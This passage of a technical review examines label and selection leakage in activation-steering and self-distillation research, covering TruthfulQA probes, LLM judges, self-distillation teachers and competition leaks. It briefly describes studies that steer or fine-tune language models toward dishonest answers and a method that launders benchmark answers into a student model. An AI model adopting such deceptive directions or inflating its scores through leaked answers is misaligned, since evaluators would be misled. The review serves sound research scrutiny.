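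LLaMA-7B scored 49.5% with few-shot prompting alone, which puts example questions and answers into the prompt, and 51.4% when ITI was added. Few-shot prompting also uses labelled answers, so it is a better baseline than the unsteered model for judging how much ITI improves the score by using labels. On LLaMA-7B, few-shot prompting alone improved the score more than ITI alone did.

Li and colleagues also applied the intervention, without refitting it, to three other sets of questions in multiple-choice form. LLaMA-7B's accuracy rose from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions, from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA and from 35.7% to 40.1% on MMLU. Answers to TruthfulQA questions are very unlikely to have helped on these sets, so the gains are good evidence that the direction's effect extends beyond TruthfulQA. They are much smaller than Alpaca's gain of 32.6 points, but they come from choosing between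 given answers, whereas Alpaca was scored on answers it wrote itself.

### The split for the probes

Li and colleagues do not state whether they split each training fold 4:1 by question or by answer. Earlier, when describing the probes in the main text, they split by question–answer pair. If they did the same inside the folds, nearly every answer in the validation fifth has another answer to the same question in the training part. With seven answers per question, the chance that the other six answers to a validation answer's question are all in the validation fifth too is about 0.2⁶, or one in 16,000.

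According to *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, a post by the benchmark's creators, many reference answers are paraphrases of other answers to the same question, written to make automatic grading easier. If these paraphrases are split between the training and validation sets, a probe could classify a validation answer correctly by matching it to a near-copy from training.

The best head's probe accuracy (about 83%) may overstate the evidence that the model represents truth internally, both because answers to the same question may be in both parts of the 4:1 split and because it is the highest of 1,024 accuracies. A split by answer would do little harm to the steering score, because both parts lie within the training fold and the test questions stay outside it whether Li and colleagues split by question or by answer. At worst, they ranked the heads by inflated accuracies and steered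 some that were not the best, which would lower the final score if it changed it at all.

A poor ranking of heads may not matter much. *Distributional Surgery for Language Model Activations* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) introduces RADIANT, a rival to ITI that picks heads from a single layer. On LLaMA-7B, applying ITI's shift to RADIANT's heads scored 26.9%, compared with 26.5% on ITI's own heads. Applying RADIANT's change to ITI's heads scored 36.7%. In this comparison, the form of the change mattered far more than the choice of heads, although both methods choose heads with probes and the test covers only one model.

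Anyone who reimplements ITI has to decide whether to split the data by question or by answer. The code in IBM's tutorial notebook *Inference-Time Intervention (ITI)* splits by question before listing the individual answers, so all answers to a question stay on the same side of the split.

### The questions used for the sweep

Li and colleagues chose the number of heads and the strength on 81 questions that may also appear in their final test. The two folds together cover all 817 questions, so the 81 are included unless they were removed, and the paper mentions no removal. The public code, *honest_llama* by likenneth, is consistent with this. Its example command sets 48 heads and a strength of 15 for a two-fold run, so both folds use the same settings.

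If the 81 questions were also in the final test, there was some selection leakage, but it was small. The bound derived earlier limits the bias from picking the best of 100 settings on 81 questions to 17 points. These questions make up a tenth of the final test, and the other 736 had no part in the choice, so the bias in the overall score is at most 1.7 points. That is far too little to explain a rise from 32.5% to 65.1%, or even the 13-point rise on LLaMA-7B. Averaging over only the other 736 questions would remove the doubt without new model runs.

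Because the ITI shift is constant, an experimenter can store it in a model's weights, and the ITI team and its collaborators have published several such models for download. In the model card for *honest_llama_7B*, jujipotle describes a version with a strength of 15 on 48 heads and reports that the stored shift improves scores on TruthfulQA. However, a single set of weights cannot store a separate shift for each of the two folds. If the stored shift came from all 817 questions, testing the model on TruthfulQA is pooled leakage, even though the paper's own scores come from held-out folds. In the instructions, likenneth describes the stored shift only as learnt from TruthfulQA, without listing the questions. Users can avoid the problem by testing these models on other datasets.

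### The judges

The grading is the largest source of uncertainty about ITI's scores. Li and colleagues graded free-form answers with two language models, one tuned to recognise truthful answers and the other to recognise informative ones. Users who follow the instructions in likenneth's code make these judges by tuning a model on TruthfulQA itself.

A judge may legitimately use the answer key, but here the steering vector and the judge learn from the same reference answers. The vector pushes the model towards whatever distinguishes the true answers from the false ones, which could include style. If the true answers are more cautious, for example, steering could make the model more cautious, and the judge could give it a higher score for that, whether or not the content had improved. Held-out folds do not prevent this, because both halves share the same style.

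Nobody can repeat the original grading because the GPT-3 models behind the judges are no longer available, as Nguyen and colleagues note. They tuned GPT-3.5 models instead and took ITI's settings from the original paper and code. The table compares the two sets of scores (truthful times informative, in per cent).

| Model | Original: unsteered | Original: with ITI | Rerun: unsteered | Rerun: with ITI |
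|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 30.5 | 43.5 | 21.2 | 26.5 |
| Alpaca | 32.5 | 65.1 | 30.4 | 37.7 |
| Vicuna | 51.5 | 74.0 | 38.2 | 49.3 |

ITI helps all three models in both the original and the rerun, but in the rerun the gain shrinks from 13 points to 5 for LLaMA-7B, from 33 to 7 for Alpaca and from 23 to 11 for Vicuna. A generally stricter judge does not explain the result for Alpaca, because its unsteered score hardly changed. The new judges might score the style of steered answers less favorably, or the rerun might differ from the original in some other way. Grading the same saved answers with both sets of judges would have distinguished these two explanations. Leakage through the splits is an unlikely explanation, since the rerun follows the original method.

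Multiple-choice answers can be scored without a judge. In the rerun, LLaMA-7B's accuracy on TruthfulQA's multiple-choice version rose 2.2 points, from 25.6% to 27.8%. The gains originally reported on Natural Questions and MMLU were about twice as large. If leaked TruthfulQA answers were responsible for ITI's effect, the gain should be largest on TruthfulQA. The datasets differ in difficulty and number of options, so this is only rough evidence against leakage.

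Even multiple-choice scores with the same name can come from different tests. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* explains that the original version computed the model's probability for each answer separately and took the most probable as its choice. Many researchers now show the model all the options at once, which lets it use test-taking tricks that don't depend on knowing the answer.

### What later studies inherited

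Nguyen and colleagues report that almost all recent work on truthfulness steering grades free-form answers with a language model tuned on the benchmark. Their own study also uses TruthfulQA and tuned judges, and it scores methods by the product of truth and informativeness. It compares against ITI, the main baseline, and several of ITI's successors, all on the same 817 questions. They report a single pair of settings for RADIANT across all the models in their main comparison, which limits selection leakage because the settings can't be tuned separately to each model's test score.

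RADIANT scored 40.4% on LLaMA-7B, well ahead of ITI. Few-shot prompting with 50 examples scored 36.1%, also beating ITI, which replicated the original finding for this model with new judges. Prompting narrowly beat ITI on Llama3-8B as well (36.3% against 35.9%), but ITI was slightly ahead on Llama2-chat-13B (57.0% against 56.0%).

Their results for few-shot prompting combined with ITI need checking. They list the same product score (40.63), share of truthful answers (45.16) and multiple-choice accuracy (35.50) for LLaMA-7B and Llama3-8B. Two different models are very unlikely to match on all three to the second decimal, so one row probably contains figures copied from the other.

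LOFiT, a fine-tuning method that trains a shift for selected attention heads, raised LLaMA-7B's score to 59.5%. Adding ITI to LOFiT changed the score by +1.4 points on LLaMA-7B, −1.2 on Llama3-8B and −0.4 on Llama2-chat-13B. ITI may add so little because both methods extract much the same information from labelled answers.

A short description of a baseline can also omit a crucial detail, such as how the method selects its answers. Nguyen and colleagues write that LITO, a successor to ITI, generates answers at increasing intervention strengths and then selects the most accurate one. LITO would be an oracle intervention if it used the answer key to select, but usable in practice if it used a trained classifier. Its full name, Learnable Intervention for Truthfulness Optimization, suggests a classifier, but a reader couldn't confirm that from their sentence alone.

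### Identical activations in training and test folds

Splitting by question does not prevent leakage if different items in a dataset produce the same activations. Zolfaghari (2026) discovered this problem in a control experiment whose result looked implausibly good (*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*).

The study fine-tuned two copies of each of five models, one on correct TruthfulQA answers and one on plausible wrong answers. It used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. Probes then distinguished the "honest" copy's activations from the "dishonest" copy's almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.9997 or higher for every model (0.5 is chance).

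A probe might reach such a score by detecting the add-on instead of anything related to honesty. To test this, Zolfaghari fine-tuned two more copies, A and B, on random subsets of data unrelated to honesty, and trained a probe to tell A from B. This probe's AUC was also close to 1.0.

The investigation found one fault in the cross-validation. Zolfaghari represented each text by its activations averaged over all tokens, and short or formulaic responses produced identical or nearly identical averages. The software divided the items at random while keeping the two classes balanced in each fold (a *stratified* split), so one copy of a duplicate could land in the training folds and the other in the test fold. The probe could then classify the test item by matching it to its duplicate in the training folds. To confirm this, Zolfaghari searched for pairs of activations that were equal bit for bit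 and checked which folds they were in.

The remedy was a *grouped* split, which gives all items in a cluster of duplicates the same identifier and keeps items with the same identifier in the same fold. This prevents leakage through duplicates, however many there are, because no test item has a copy in training.

After the correction, the control probe still had an AUC between 0.992 and 1.0 at the first layer, and it reached 1.0 at some layer in every model. Zolfaghari gives no figures from before the correction, so the size of the leak is unknown. Although the suspiciously high score led to the leak's discovery, the leak cannot have been the main reason for that score. Any two fine-tuned copies of a model seem to differ consistently enough for a simple probe to tell them apart.

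A steering vector built by subtracting one fine-tuned model's activations from another's will include these traces of fine-tuning. In Zolfaghari's models, the fine-tuning trace was nearly perpendicular to the honesty direction, with average cosines between 0.016 and 0.048. Removing the trace still raised the honesty probe's log-loss (a penalty for confident mistakes) by 4% to 23%. The control figures for three training runs of Gemma-2-2B are identical to the last digit, so they probably come from one control experiment listed three times.

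Zolfaghari also grouped the honesty data by question, so that the correct and incorrect answers to a question stayed together. The AUC fell by less than 0.007 for most models and by 0.019 at most, which suggests that separating answers to the same question had inflated the scores only slightly. This is weak evidence about ITI's probes, because Zolfaghari's two classes came from different fine-tuned models, which are easy to tell apart either way. ITI's probes compare true and false answers within one model.

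On reworded questions, the AUCs were only 0.52 to 0.59. Zolfaghari concludes that the direction depends on the wording of the questions, but this is hard to reconcile with its AUC above 0.99 on MMLU questions for four of the five models. A change in the add-ons could also explain the low AUCs. Zolfaghari notes that the add-ons in the rewording test may have been configured differently, because the original computing environment was lost. If the probe partly detects a particular add-on, it could fail on a new one whatever the wording.

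The rewording test used 106 questions that the study describes as held out. But the study also lists 800 TruthfulQA training samples for three of the models, at one sample per question, and TruthfulQA has only 817 questions. If 800 is the number used rather than the maximum allowed, at most 17 questions were left out of fine-tuning. The 106 may have been held out only from the probe, or the replacement add-ons may have used less data.

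### Protocols compared

Two benchmarks from 2025 tried to compare steering methods under common rules. AxBench, by Wu, Arora and colleagues, tests whether steering can make a model bring a given concept, such as a particular topic, into its answers. *SteeringSafety*, by Siu, Crispino and colleagues, uses five methods to steer three models towards or away from harmful, biased and hallucinated output, and measures side effects on everything else in its 17 datasets. The table compares both benchmarks with ITI, contrastive activation addition (Panickssery and colleagues) and Zolfaghari's small steering experiment.

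| Study | Source of labels | Unit of split | Data used to choose layer and strength | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Inference-Time Intervention* | TruthfulQA's true and false reference answers | Question for the two test folds; not stated for the probes' 4:1 split | Heads: validation part of the training fold. Number of heads and strength: 81 questions | Two tuned language-model judges; multiple choice |
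| Panickssery and colleagues | Letter that shows the behaviour | Question | Layer: the 50 test questions for each behaviour. Strength: fixed multiples, all reported | Probability of the labelled letter |
| AxBench | Generated texts with and without the concept | Instruction | Strength: half of each concept's instructions. Layers: two per model, both reported | Language-model judge, on the other half |
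| Siu and colleagues | Existing datasets, with some wrong answers written by GPT-4.1-mini | Prompt, balanced by category | Grid search using separate training and validation splits | String matching or language-model judges |
| Zolfaghari | First correct and first incorrect TruthfulQA answer, each used to fine-tune a copy of the model | Question, described as held out | Layer: the best probe score. Strength: five values, all reported | Similarity to the correct and incorrect reference answers |

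Of the studies in the table, only Panickssery and colleagues say they chose a layer using their test questions. They and Zolfaghari report results at every strength, which avoids the same problem for α because readers see the failures as well as the successes.

AxBench uses ten instructions per concept, five for choosing the steering strength and five for the score. With only five instructions to guide the choice, chance will often favour a strength that is not the best, and the method then scores lower than it could have. The score is still a fair estimate of what the whole procedure achieves, because the other five instructions had no influence on the choice. An experimenter who chose and scored on all ten would get a higher score, but it would overstate what the procedure achieves.

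Siu and colleagues stratify BBQ, a test of social stereotypes, by demographic group, so that each split contains the same mix of groups. This prevents a vector from being trained only on questions about age and tested only on questions about religion. But BBQ's questions come from templates, and one template yields many nearly identical questions. Stratifying by demographic group can put these similar questions in both the training and test sets unless the split is also grouped by template.

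Measurements of side effects are much less exposed to this kind of leakage. Siu and colleagues measure side effects as the typical size of the change in score, up or down, on all datasets other than the one targeted by steering. The steering vector contains no answers from those other datasets, and nobody chose the layer to improve scores on them. For example, steering models to answer harmful requests made them more sycophantic, and a leak of labels from the harmfulness data would not produce that result.

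*SteeringSafety* searches every second layer from 25% to 80% of the way through the model, and includes a check on ordinary prompts meant to exclude vectors that disturb the model too much. As printed, the rule removes settings whose average divergence from the unsteered model is *less* than 0.1, which would keep the disruptive ones. This is presumably an error in the text, since the procedure it cites, from earlier work on refusal, discards settings above that threshold. A researcher who followed the printed description would select different vectors.

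In at least one of these studies, the score stopped measuring the intended behaviour. Zolfaghari steered Llama-3.1-8B on 60 questions and counted an answer as incorrect if it resembled the incorrect reference answer more than the correct one. The rate of incorrect answers rose from 53% without steering to 80% with a push in the dishonest direction, and to 78% with an equal push the opposite way. Most of the steered outputs that Zolfaghari inspected were short strings repeated over and over, which the similarity measure still sorted into correct and incorrect. If the study had tested only the push in the dishonest direction, the 27-point rise on held-out questions would have looked like evidence that the direction controls honesty.

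## Training on interventions built from answers

A steering vector normally affects a model only while the experimenter applies it. To make the effect permanent, the experimenter can write the vector into the weights, train a model on text that a steered model produced, or train the model to match a copy of itself that has seen the answer. The Mercury question from earlier, whose label is B, shows where a test answer could enter each process.

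### Writing a vector into the weights

A layer often ends by multiplying its input z by a matrix of weights W and adding a fixed list of numbers b, the *bias*. Steering that output gives

Wz + b + αv,

so replacing b with b + αv has exactly the same effect. Many recent models have no biases, in which case the experimenter adds one. The matrix alone cannot hold the vector, as *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) points out, because the product Wz changes with the input while αv does not. Removing a direction d of length 1 from the output is different, since the matrix W − ddᵀW does this without any bias.

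Any leak of the Mercury question's answer happens when the experimenter subtracts the activations for A from those for B. Copying the result into the weights adds no further label information. The model uses the same bias for every question, so each answer contributes as little to it as it did to the average.

The conversion also works approximately in the other direction. *First-Order Steering* (2026) derives steering vectors from the weight changes that training produced. Such a vector contains information from whatever labels the training used, so if the Mercury question was in the training data, its answer had already influenced the weights before anyone computed the vector.

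### Training on text written with the answer

Text can contain many answers. In the earlier example of a second model trained on steered explanations, the subtraction uses the label "Mercury", and the second model then learns that label by training on the sentence "Mercury has the shortest year".

STaR, a method from 2022, is an earlier form of this that needs no vector. The model writes explanations, some of them with the correct answer as a hint. The experimenter keeps the explanations that reach the right answer and trains the model on them (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026, *Self-Distilled Reasoner*). The Mercury label could enter as the hint and again through the filter. Removing the hint would not keep the label out, because a model that guesses between A and B will write some explanations ending in B, and the filter keeps only those.

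In *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation*, Lu, Chaudhury and colleagues (2026) combine steering with training. They had a model attempt 512 maths problems four times each and checked the final answers. Their steering vector is the mean activation for correct attempts that finished within a token budget, minus the mean for all other attempts. They chose the layer and strength on separate problems, by restarting the model partway through attempts that were wrong or over budget. In one 8-billion-parameter model, the best setting raised the share of correct completions from 26.6% to 66.0%. They then trained a student to match a steered copy of the original model. The student averaged 71.9% on four maths contests, up from 67.6% before training.

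This method uses the Mercury label only if the question is among the 512 problems or those used to choose the settings. The training stage uses problems without their answers. If a test question appeared only there, the student would have been trained on the question, but its label would not have leaked.

### A teacher that has seen the solution

The main current method of this kind is *on-policy self-distillation* (OPSD), which Zhao and colleagues introduced in January 2026. "Distillation" means training one model, the student, to match another's predictions, and "on-policy" means that the student trains on its own attempts. In OPSD the teacher is a frozen copy of the same model with more information in its prompt. Each training step works as follows:

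1. The student reads a problem and writes an attempt, of up to 1,024 tokens in the original experiments.
2. The teacher reads the problem, a verified solution and the student's attempt. It writes nothing, but at each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token.
3. The student's weights change so that its own probabilities at those positions move towards the teacher's.

The objective to minimise is

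L = E[(1/|ŷ|) Σₙ KL(p_T(· | x, y\*, ŷ_<n) ‖ p_S(· | x, ŷ_<n))],

where x is the problem, y\* the solution, ŷ the student's attempt and ŷ_<n the part of it before position n. p_T and p_S are the teacher's and student's predictions. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p_T ln(p_T/p_S), summed over all tokens in the vocabulary.

Suppose the student has written "The planet with the shortest year is" and gives Venus a probability of 0.6 and Mercury 0.4. The teacher, which is given the solution, assigns them 0.1 and 0.9. The divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.4) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.6) = 0.73 − 0.18 = 0.55. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026), a critical review of OPSD, shows that the gradient for each token's score is proportional to p_S − p_T, the student's probability minus the teacher's. This difference is −0.5 for Mercury, so training raises Mercury's score.

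The label therefore enters through the teacher's prompt and reaches the student through the figure of 0.9. Checking only the student's inputs would miss the leak, because they contain the question but not the answer.

Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters and tested them on three maths contests. After 100 steps, average accuracy had risen from 37.1% to 42.5% for the 1.7B model, from 61.2% to 61.4% for the 4B model and from 61.8% to 63.4% for the 8B model. They also report peak scores of 43.4%, 63.6% and 64.8%, using the best checkpoint for each contest. Choosing checkpoints by their scores on the test contests is selection leakage. For the 4B model, it accounts for 2.2 points of the 2.4-point gain to the peak score.

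### Changing what the teacher sees

A gain after OPSD does not prove that the student learned from the solution. A worked solution also changes the style and length of the teacher's prompt. Qwen3 models also have a *thinking mode*, in which they reason at length before answering. The original recipe uses a teacher in thinking mode and a student that answers directly, so the student could improve by imitating the thinking mode.

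In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*, Li, Xue and colleagues (2026) removed this difference by using the same mode for teacher and student. They trained five models with three kinds of teacher prompt and sampled eight answers to each question from four contests. The table gives the average change in accuracy after training, in percentage points.

| What the teacher sees besides the problem | Attempts of up to 256 tokens | Attempts of up to 1,024 tokens |
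|---|---|---|
| Full solution | +0.9 | −1.0 |
| Another problem and its solution | −0.7 | −1.0 |
| Final answer only | −3.7 | −5.0 |

The bare answer, which is just the label, did the most harm. Whether it was correct made little difference. In a further test with whole-number answers, Qwen3-1.7B rose from 34.0% to 39.9% with correct answers and to 40.8% or 42.2% with two kinds of wrong ones. OLMo-3-7B-Think fell from 63.5% to 57.4% with correct answers and to 56.9% or 58.9% with wrong ones. One reason may be that the answer gives the teacher little to pass on. Before training, the teacher's most likely next token matched the student's at 98.0% of positions when the teacher had only the answer, and at 93.3% when it had the full solution.

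Ichihara, Iwase and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?*, ran a similar comparison and told the teacher that the other problem's solution was not a hint. The averages below are over three contests for Qwen3-4B, with thinking mode off for both teacher and student.

| What the teacher sees besides the problem | Accuracy after training (%) |
|---|---|
| (Untrained model) | 18.7 |
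| Its own solution | 23.1 |
| Another maths problem and its solution | 26.1 |
| One fixed algebra problem and its solution | 28.5 |
| The same algebra problem with an error in its solution | 29.6 |
| A physics problem and its solution | 15.9 |
| The sum 1 + 1 and its solution | 4.3 |
| Final answer only | 15.3 |
| Nothing | 0.8 |

A substantial worked example in mathematics helped even when it was wrong or solved a different problem. Each row comes from a single training run, so small differences mean little. The last row is puzzling because a teacher with the same prompt as the student would make identical predictions, leaving the student nothing to learn. The collapse to 0.8% must come from some other difference in the prompts or training. The final answer helped a great deal compared with that row, so it may not be the reason its run scored below the untrained model.

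Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Should a Self-Teacher See?*, found no such loss. Their answer-only teachers improved all three Qwen3 models, by 6.2 points at 1.7B, 3.3 at 4B and 4.6 at 8B. The results were within 0.2 points of those with the full solution at 4B and 8B, and 1.8 points lower at 1.7B. These are peak scores over eight checkpoints, which favours the trained models, but whether the teacher was in thinking mode probably matters more. Tian and colleagues used the original recipe with a thinking teacher. Ichihara and colleagues used the same setup for Qwen3-1.7B, where the answer-only teacher also helped, as did a teacher with no extra information.

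Qiu and Agarwal (2026), in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, tested this explanation with three training runs per condition. They paired thinking teachers with students that answered directly, and either gave the teacher the solution or withheld it. Students scored higher when the teacher did not have the solution, by 1.4 points at 1.7B, 15.2 at 4B and 8.6 at 8B, although the difference at 1.7B could be chance. When everything ran in the same mode, OPSD with the solution gave no lasting gain.

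The solution may still improve training. Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, wrote six versions of the reference for each of 5,319 problems, from the bare answer to a complete reasoning trace, and compared each version with a thinking teacher that had no reference. On 384 test problems, Qwen3-1.7B gained 1.8 points without a reference, 1.7 with a wrong answer, 2.4 with the correct answer and 3.1 with a polished solution. The polished solution's 1.3-point advantage over training without a reference is not statistically significant after correcting for testing six versions. After 50 steps, SmolLM3-3B scored 2.0 points higher with the complete trace than without a reference, but by step 100 both students scored below the untrained model.

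*Privileged Teachers Were Never About Teaching Knowledge* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues, more radically, that OPSD works by moving the student away from the teacher. The argument depends on a cap that Zhao and colleagues put on each token's term in the divergence to stop a few tokens from dominating. Later studies set the cap at 0.05. In the Mercury example, the term for Mercury is 0.73, so the cap replaces it with a constant, and small changes to the student no longer affect it. Only the term for Venus, 0.1 ln(0.1/p_S), still changes with the student, and it shrinks as Venus becomes more likely. The training step therefore makes Venus more likely, although the teacher gives it a probability of only 0.1.

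He and colleagues used a far lower cap of 0.0000001, which makes such reversals much more common. But Li and colleagues also saw the gap between teacher and student widen during training in eight of ten models, using a cap of 0.05 and attempts of up to 1,024 tokens. He and colleagues then trained students to move away from the teacher. Qwen3-4B's accuracy on one 30-question contest rose from 23.1% to as much as 67.1%, and its responses became almost four times as long. With unrelated solutions, accuracy still reached 60.4%. These students answered with thinking mode off, so they may simply have gone back to reasoning at length.

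On this evidence, most of the gain from OPSD comes from the changed context and the thinking mode, with at most a few points from the solution itself. The teacher does use the solution. Qiu and Agarwal selected problems that the models had failed 12 times in a row, and the solution raised the teacher's accuracy on them from 0–3% to 41–64%. But being able to finish a problem did not make the same teachers good judges of the student's work, as they recognised at most 25.5% of flawed attempts as flawed.

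### A perfect teacher that teaches nothing

Feng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *PAST*, prove that even a teacher that always succeeds may leave the student unchanged. They consider a teacher that sees extra information U, which in their method includes the student's whole attempt. Let q_U be the teacher's prediction at some position, and let q̄ be the average of its predictions over every U that is possible given the text so far. For any student π that sees only that text,

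E[KL(q_U ‖ π)] = E[KL(q_U ‖ q̄)] + E[KL(q̄ ‖ π)].

The student appears on the right-hand side only in the comparison with the average q̄, so training can't bring the student closer to the teacher than q̄ is.

A simple case reproduces their result. A response consists of T digits, each 0 or 1, and is correct if all the digits are the same. The student picks each digit at random, so it succeeds with probability 2 × (1/2)ᵀ = 2^(1−T), or 0.2% for ten digits. The teacher looks up the last digit of the student's attempt and predicts that digit at every position. A response that followed these predictions would always be correct. But the last digit can't be predicted from the earlier ones, so the teacher's predictions average out to 50% for 0 and 50% for 1 at each position, the same as the student's. Even after perfect training, the student still succeeds 0.2% of the time.

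The proof shows what can happen but not how often. Feng and colleagues' own method, which adapts the teacher to the student's attempts, averaged 48.4% on three contests, compared with 42.8% for ordinary OPSD.

The averaging also does not protect against leaked test answers. It cancels only information that varies while the visible text stays the same, such as the last random digit. The answer to the Mercury question is always B, so the average still points to B and the student can learn it.

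### Two meanings of leakage

Papers on self-distillation often use "leakage" for a failure that involves no test data. In *DemoPSD* (2026), *privileged information leakage* means that the student picks up links between training problems and their reference solutions, because it is imitating a teacher whose knowledge it does not have. The paper expresses the difficulty as

I(yₜ; y\* | x, y_<t) > 0.

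This means the teacher's next token yₜ still depends on the solution y\* when the problem and earlier tokens are fixed. A student without the solution cannot reproduce that dependence when given a new problem, but a large enough student could do so on a training problem with one fixed solution by memorising the solution.

This failure can occur even with perfectly separated data, and it usually lowers the score. The student learns to write as confidently as a model that has read the solution, and *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) notes that such training can suppress checking and self-correction. When He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B without the cap, it moved closer to the teacher, but its responses shortened from 3,900 to 2,500 tokens and its accuracy fell from 14.8% to about 9.4%.

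Label leakage, as defined earlier, occurs only when evaluation answers reach training, and it raises the score. Memorising that the answer to the Mercury question is B doesn't help a model with other questions, but it earns a point if the test repeats that question. *Data Laundering* (2024) deliberately produced such a leak by passing knowledge of a benchmark from a teacher model to a student model through an intermediate dataset. The transfer worked even when the answer choices in that dataset were meaningless, so searching it for test answers would have found nothing.

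No one appears to have documented a published self-distillation result in which the teacher's prompts contained the test answers. This is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because such a leak would not be visible in the student's inputs. Comparing a teacher given the matching solution with one given another problem's solution provides better evidence. If test problems had slipped into the training set, only the teacher with the matching solution would have passed on their answers. In experiments by Ichihara and colleagues, the other problem's solution gave the higher score in eight of nine combinations of model and contest, so a large leak of this kind is unlikely there. They also excluded the test contests from their pool of worked examples.

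The 1,024-token limit also reduces the risk for long problems. In Li and colleagues' tests, untrained Qwen3 models wrote about 5,500 tokens per contest problem with thinking mode off. If attempts during training are similarly long, most reach the limit before the final answer, where the teacher's access to the label would matter most. The limit doesn't reduce the risk for short quiz questions, which can be answered within it.

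Answers can also leak into material meant to exclude them. Tian and colleagues had a language model write hints for the teacher and told it not to reveal the answer. A search for the answer's exact text found nothing, but an audit of 1,200 problems, done with the help of a language model, found that 1.4% of one type of hint gave the answer away in other words. The rate was 4.2% when a smaller model wrote the hints. These were training problems, so the leak could make the comparison between types of hint less clear but could not inflate the test score.

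After training, the usual check for contamination may fail. In *Leaky Students*, Lu, Patterson and colleagues (2026) tried to identify which problems and reference answers a teacher had used by querying the trained student. They assumed that the investigator also has the original model, the teacher, the training settings and similar data for training comparison models. In one maths experiment with 512 records from the training set and 512 others, scoring each record by the probability the student gave its reference answer produced an AUROC of 0.516, barely better than guessing. They then sampled new responses from the student and looked for tokens to which it gave a higher probability than any of eight comparison models trained without those records. This method averaged an AUROC of 0.875 across 15 students in mathematics, medicine and programming. It can show that a test question's record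 was probably in the training set, but measuring how much the record raised the score would require training a second student without it.

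## Leakage cases in machine-learning competitions

Leaked answers are better documented in machine-learning competitions than in steering research. Organisers rank every team against a hidden answer key, so outsiders can often work out how much a leak improved a team's score. On Kaggle, the most widely used platform, contestants receive labelled training data and submit predictions for every item in an unlabelled test set. During the contest, a *public leaderboard* shows each submission's score on one part of the test set. The score on the other, *private* part decides who wins.

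### Clues in the way organisers assembled the data

In KDD Cup 2008, contestants had to detect breast cancer from X-ray images. The training data covered 1,712 patients, 118 of them with cancer. Software had marked about 100,000 suspicious spots and described each one with 117 measurements. Each patient also had an identification number. The winners, Perlich, Melville and colleagues (2008), in *Breast Cancer Identification*, describe how they plotted these numbers and found groups with very different cancer rates:

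| Patient number | Patients | Share with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 20,000 | 254 | 36% |
| 100,000 to 500,000 | 414 | 1% |
| 4,000,000 to 4,870,000 | 21 | 86% |
| Above 4,870,000 | 1,023 | 0% |

The organisers later explained that they had combined data from different periods to include more cancer cases. The numbers probably reflected those periods, and the same pattern held in the test data.

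In the first of the contest's two tasks, contestants ranked the spots by how likely they were to be cancer. The score, at most 0.1, measured how many cancer patients the ranking would catch at a tolerable rate of false alarms. Adding the number group raised a basic model's score from 0.0834 to 0.0882 on patients the team had kept out of training. The team won with 0.0933 against the runner-up's 0.089, according to its longer account (Rosset, Perlich and colleagues (2009), in *Medical Data Mining*). The gain from the leak was about as large as the winning margin.

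The patient number mattered far more in the second task, which was to list as many healthy patients as possible without including anyone who had cancer. Models without the patient number typically made their first mistake within about 200 patients, while models with it typically made theirs after about 1,100. The team submitted 1,020 patients and won by a wide margin.

Deleting the patient numbers would not have removed the leak. Perlich and colleagues trained a classifier on only the non-cancerous spots to predict the patient-number group from the 117 measurements. It reached an AUROC of 0.865 for the lowest-numbered group and 0.75 for the highest. Any contestant's model could therefore have learned part of the leaked information from the images, and Perlich and colleagues think all the reported scores were probably too high.

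A steering experiment could contain a similar clue if the two halves of each contrastive pair came from different sources. For example, if people wrote the correct answers and a language model wrote the incorrect ones, a probe could learn to detect who wrote an answer instead of whether it is correct. Testing the probe on held-out pairs from the same two sources would not reveal the problem.

Removing answers from a dataset can also leave clues to them. The INFORMS 2008 contest asked which hospital records involved pneumonia, so the organisers deleted the pneumonia codes. Some records then had no diagnosis left, although another field still marked them as medical records. In the test data, every such record was a pneumonia case. Rosset and colleagues, who won this contest too, estimate that this clue alone gave an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.83 for the runner-up's whole entry.

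Their own entry scored 0.88 with the clue as an explicit input, but their automatic feature-building software reached the same score without it, probably because some of its features captured the clue. A modeller can therefore benefit from such a leak unknowingly. One warning sign was that a logistic regression's score rose from 0.80 to 0.88 when the team treated the number of diagnoses as a category instead of a quantity, a large gain for such a small change. Similarly, some of the hints that Tian and colleagues' language model wrote for a teacher gave the answer away without containing its exact text.

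File handling can also reveal labels. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest to find artificial signals in radio-telescope data. The organisers had processed the files in order of their labels, so the timestamps revealed the labels. They had also computed the artificial signals with 16-bit numbers and the background with 32-bit numbers, which created a tiny difference in averages that was enough to separate the two classes. If an experimenter saved the activations for correct and incorrect answers at different precisions, a probe could separate them in the same way.

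In a 2023 contest to predict how long AI models take to run, the organisers shuffled two groups of data with the same random seed, and teams improved their scores by applying the order of one group to the other. Shuffling the answer options in a training set and a test set with the same seed could cause a similar problem.

### Contestants who looked up the answers

*Leakage in data mining* cites the INFORMS 2010 and IJCNN 2011 contests as recent controversies. In both, contestants could find information that a real forecaster would not have had.

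Contestants in the INFORMS 2010 competition had to predict whether a stock's price would rise or fall over the next 60 minutes. The data included share prices and market indices at five-minute intervals, so contestants who used later entries could see how the market had moved during that hour. Most of the top finishers used such future information, according to IEOR Tools' *INFORMS Data Mining Competition leaders used Open Source software* (2010), a blog post by a contestant.

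The organisers published an overall ranking and another for entries that did not use future information. No team is in the top three of both lists in KDnuggets' *Predicting stock price movements (over 60 minutes)* (2010). Separate rankings show the effect of the leak, just as a steering paper can report an oracle intervention separately from its usable results. But they work only if the organisers can tell who used the information. In steering, the equivalent of looking ahead is using activations from the finished answer to decide whether to steer it.

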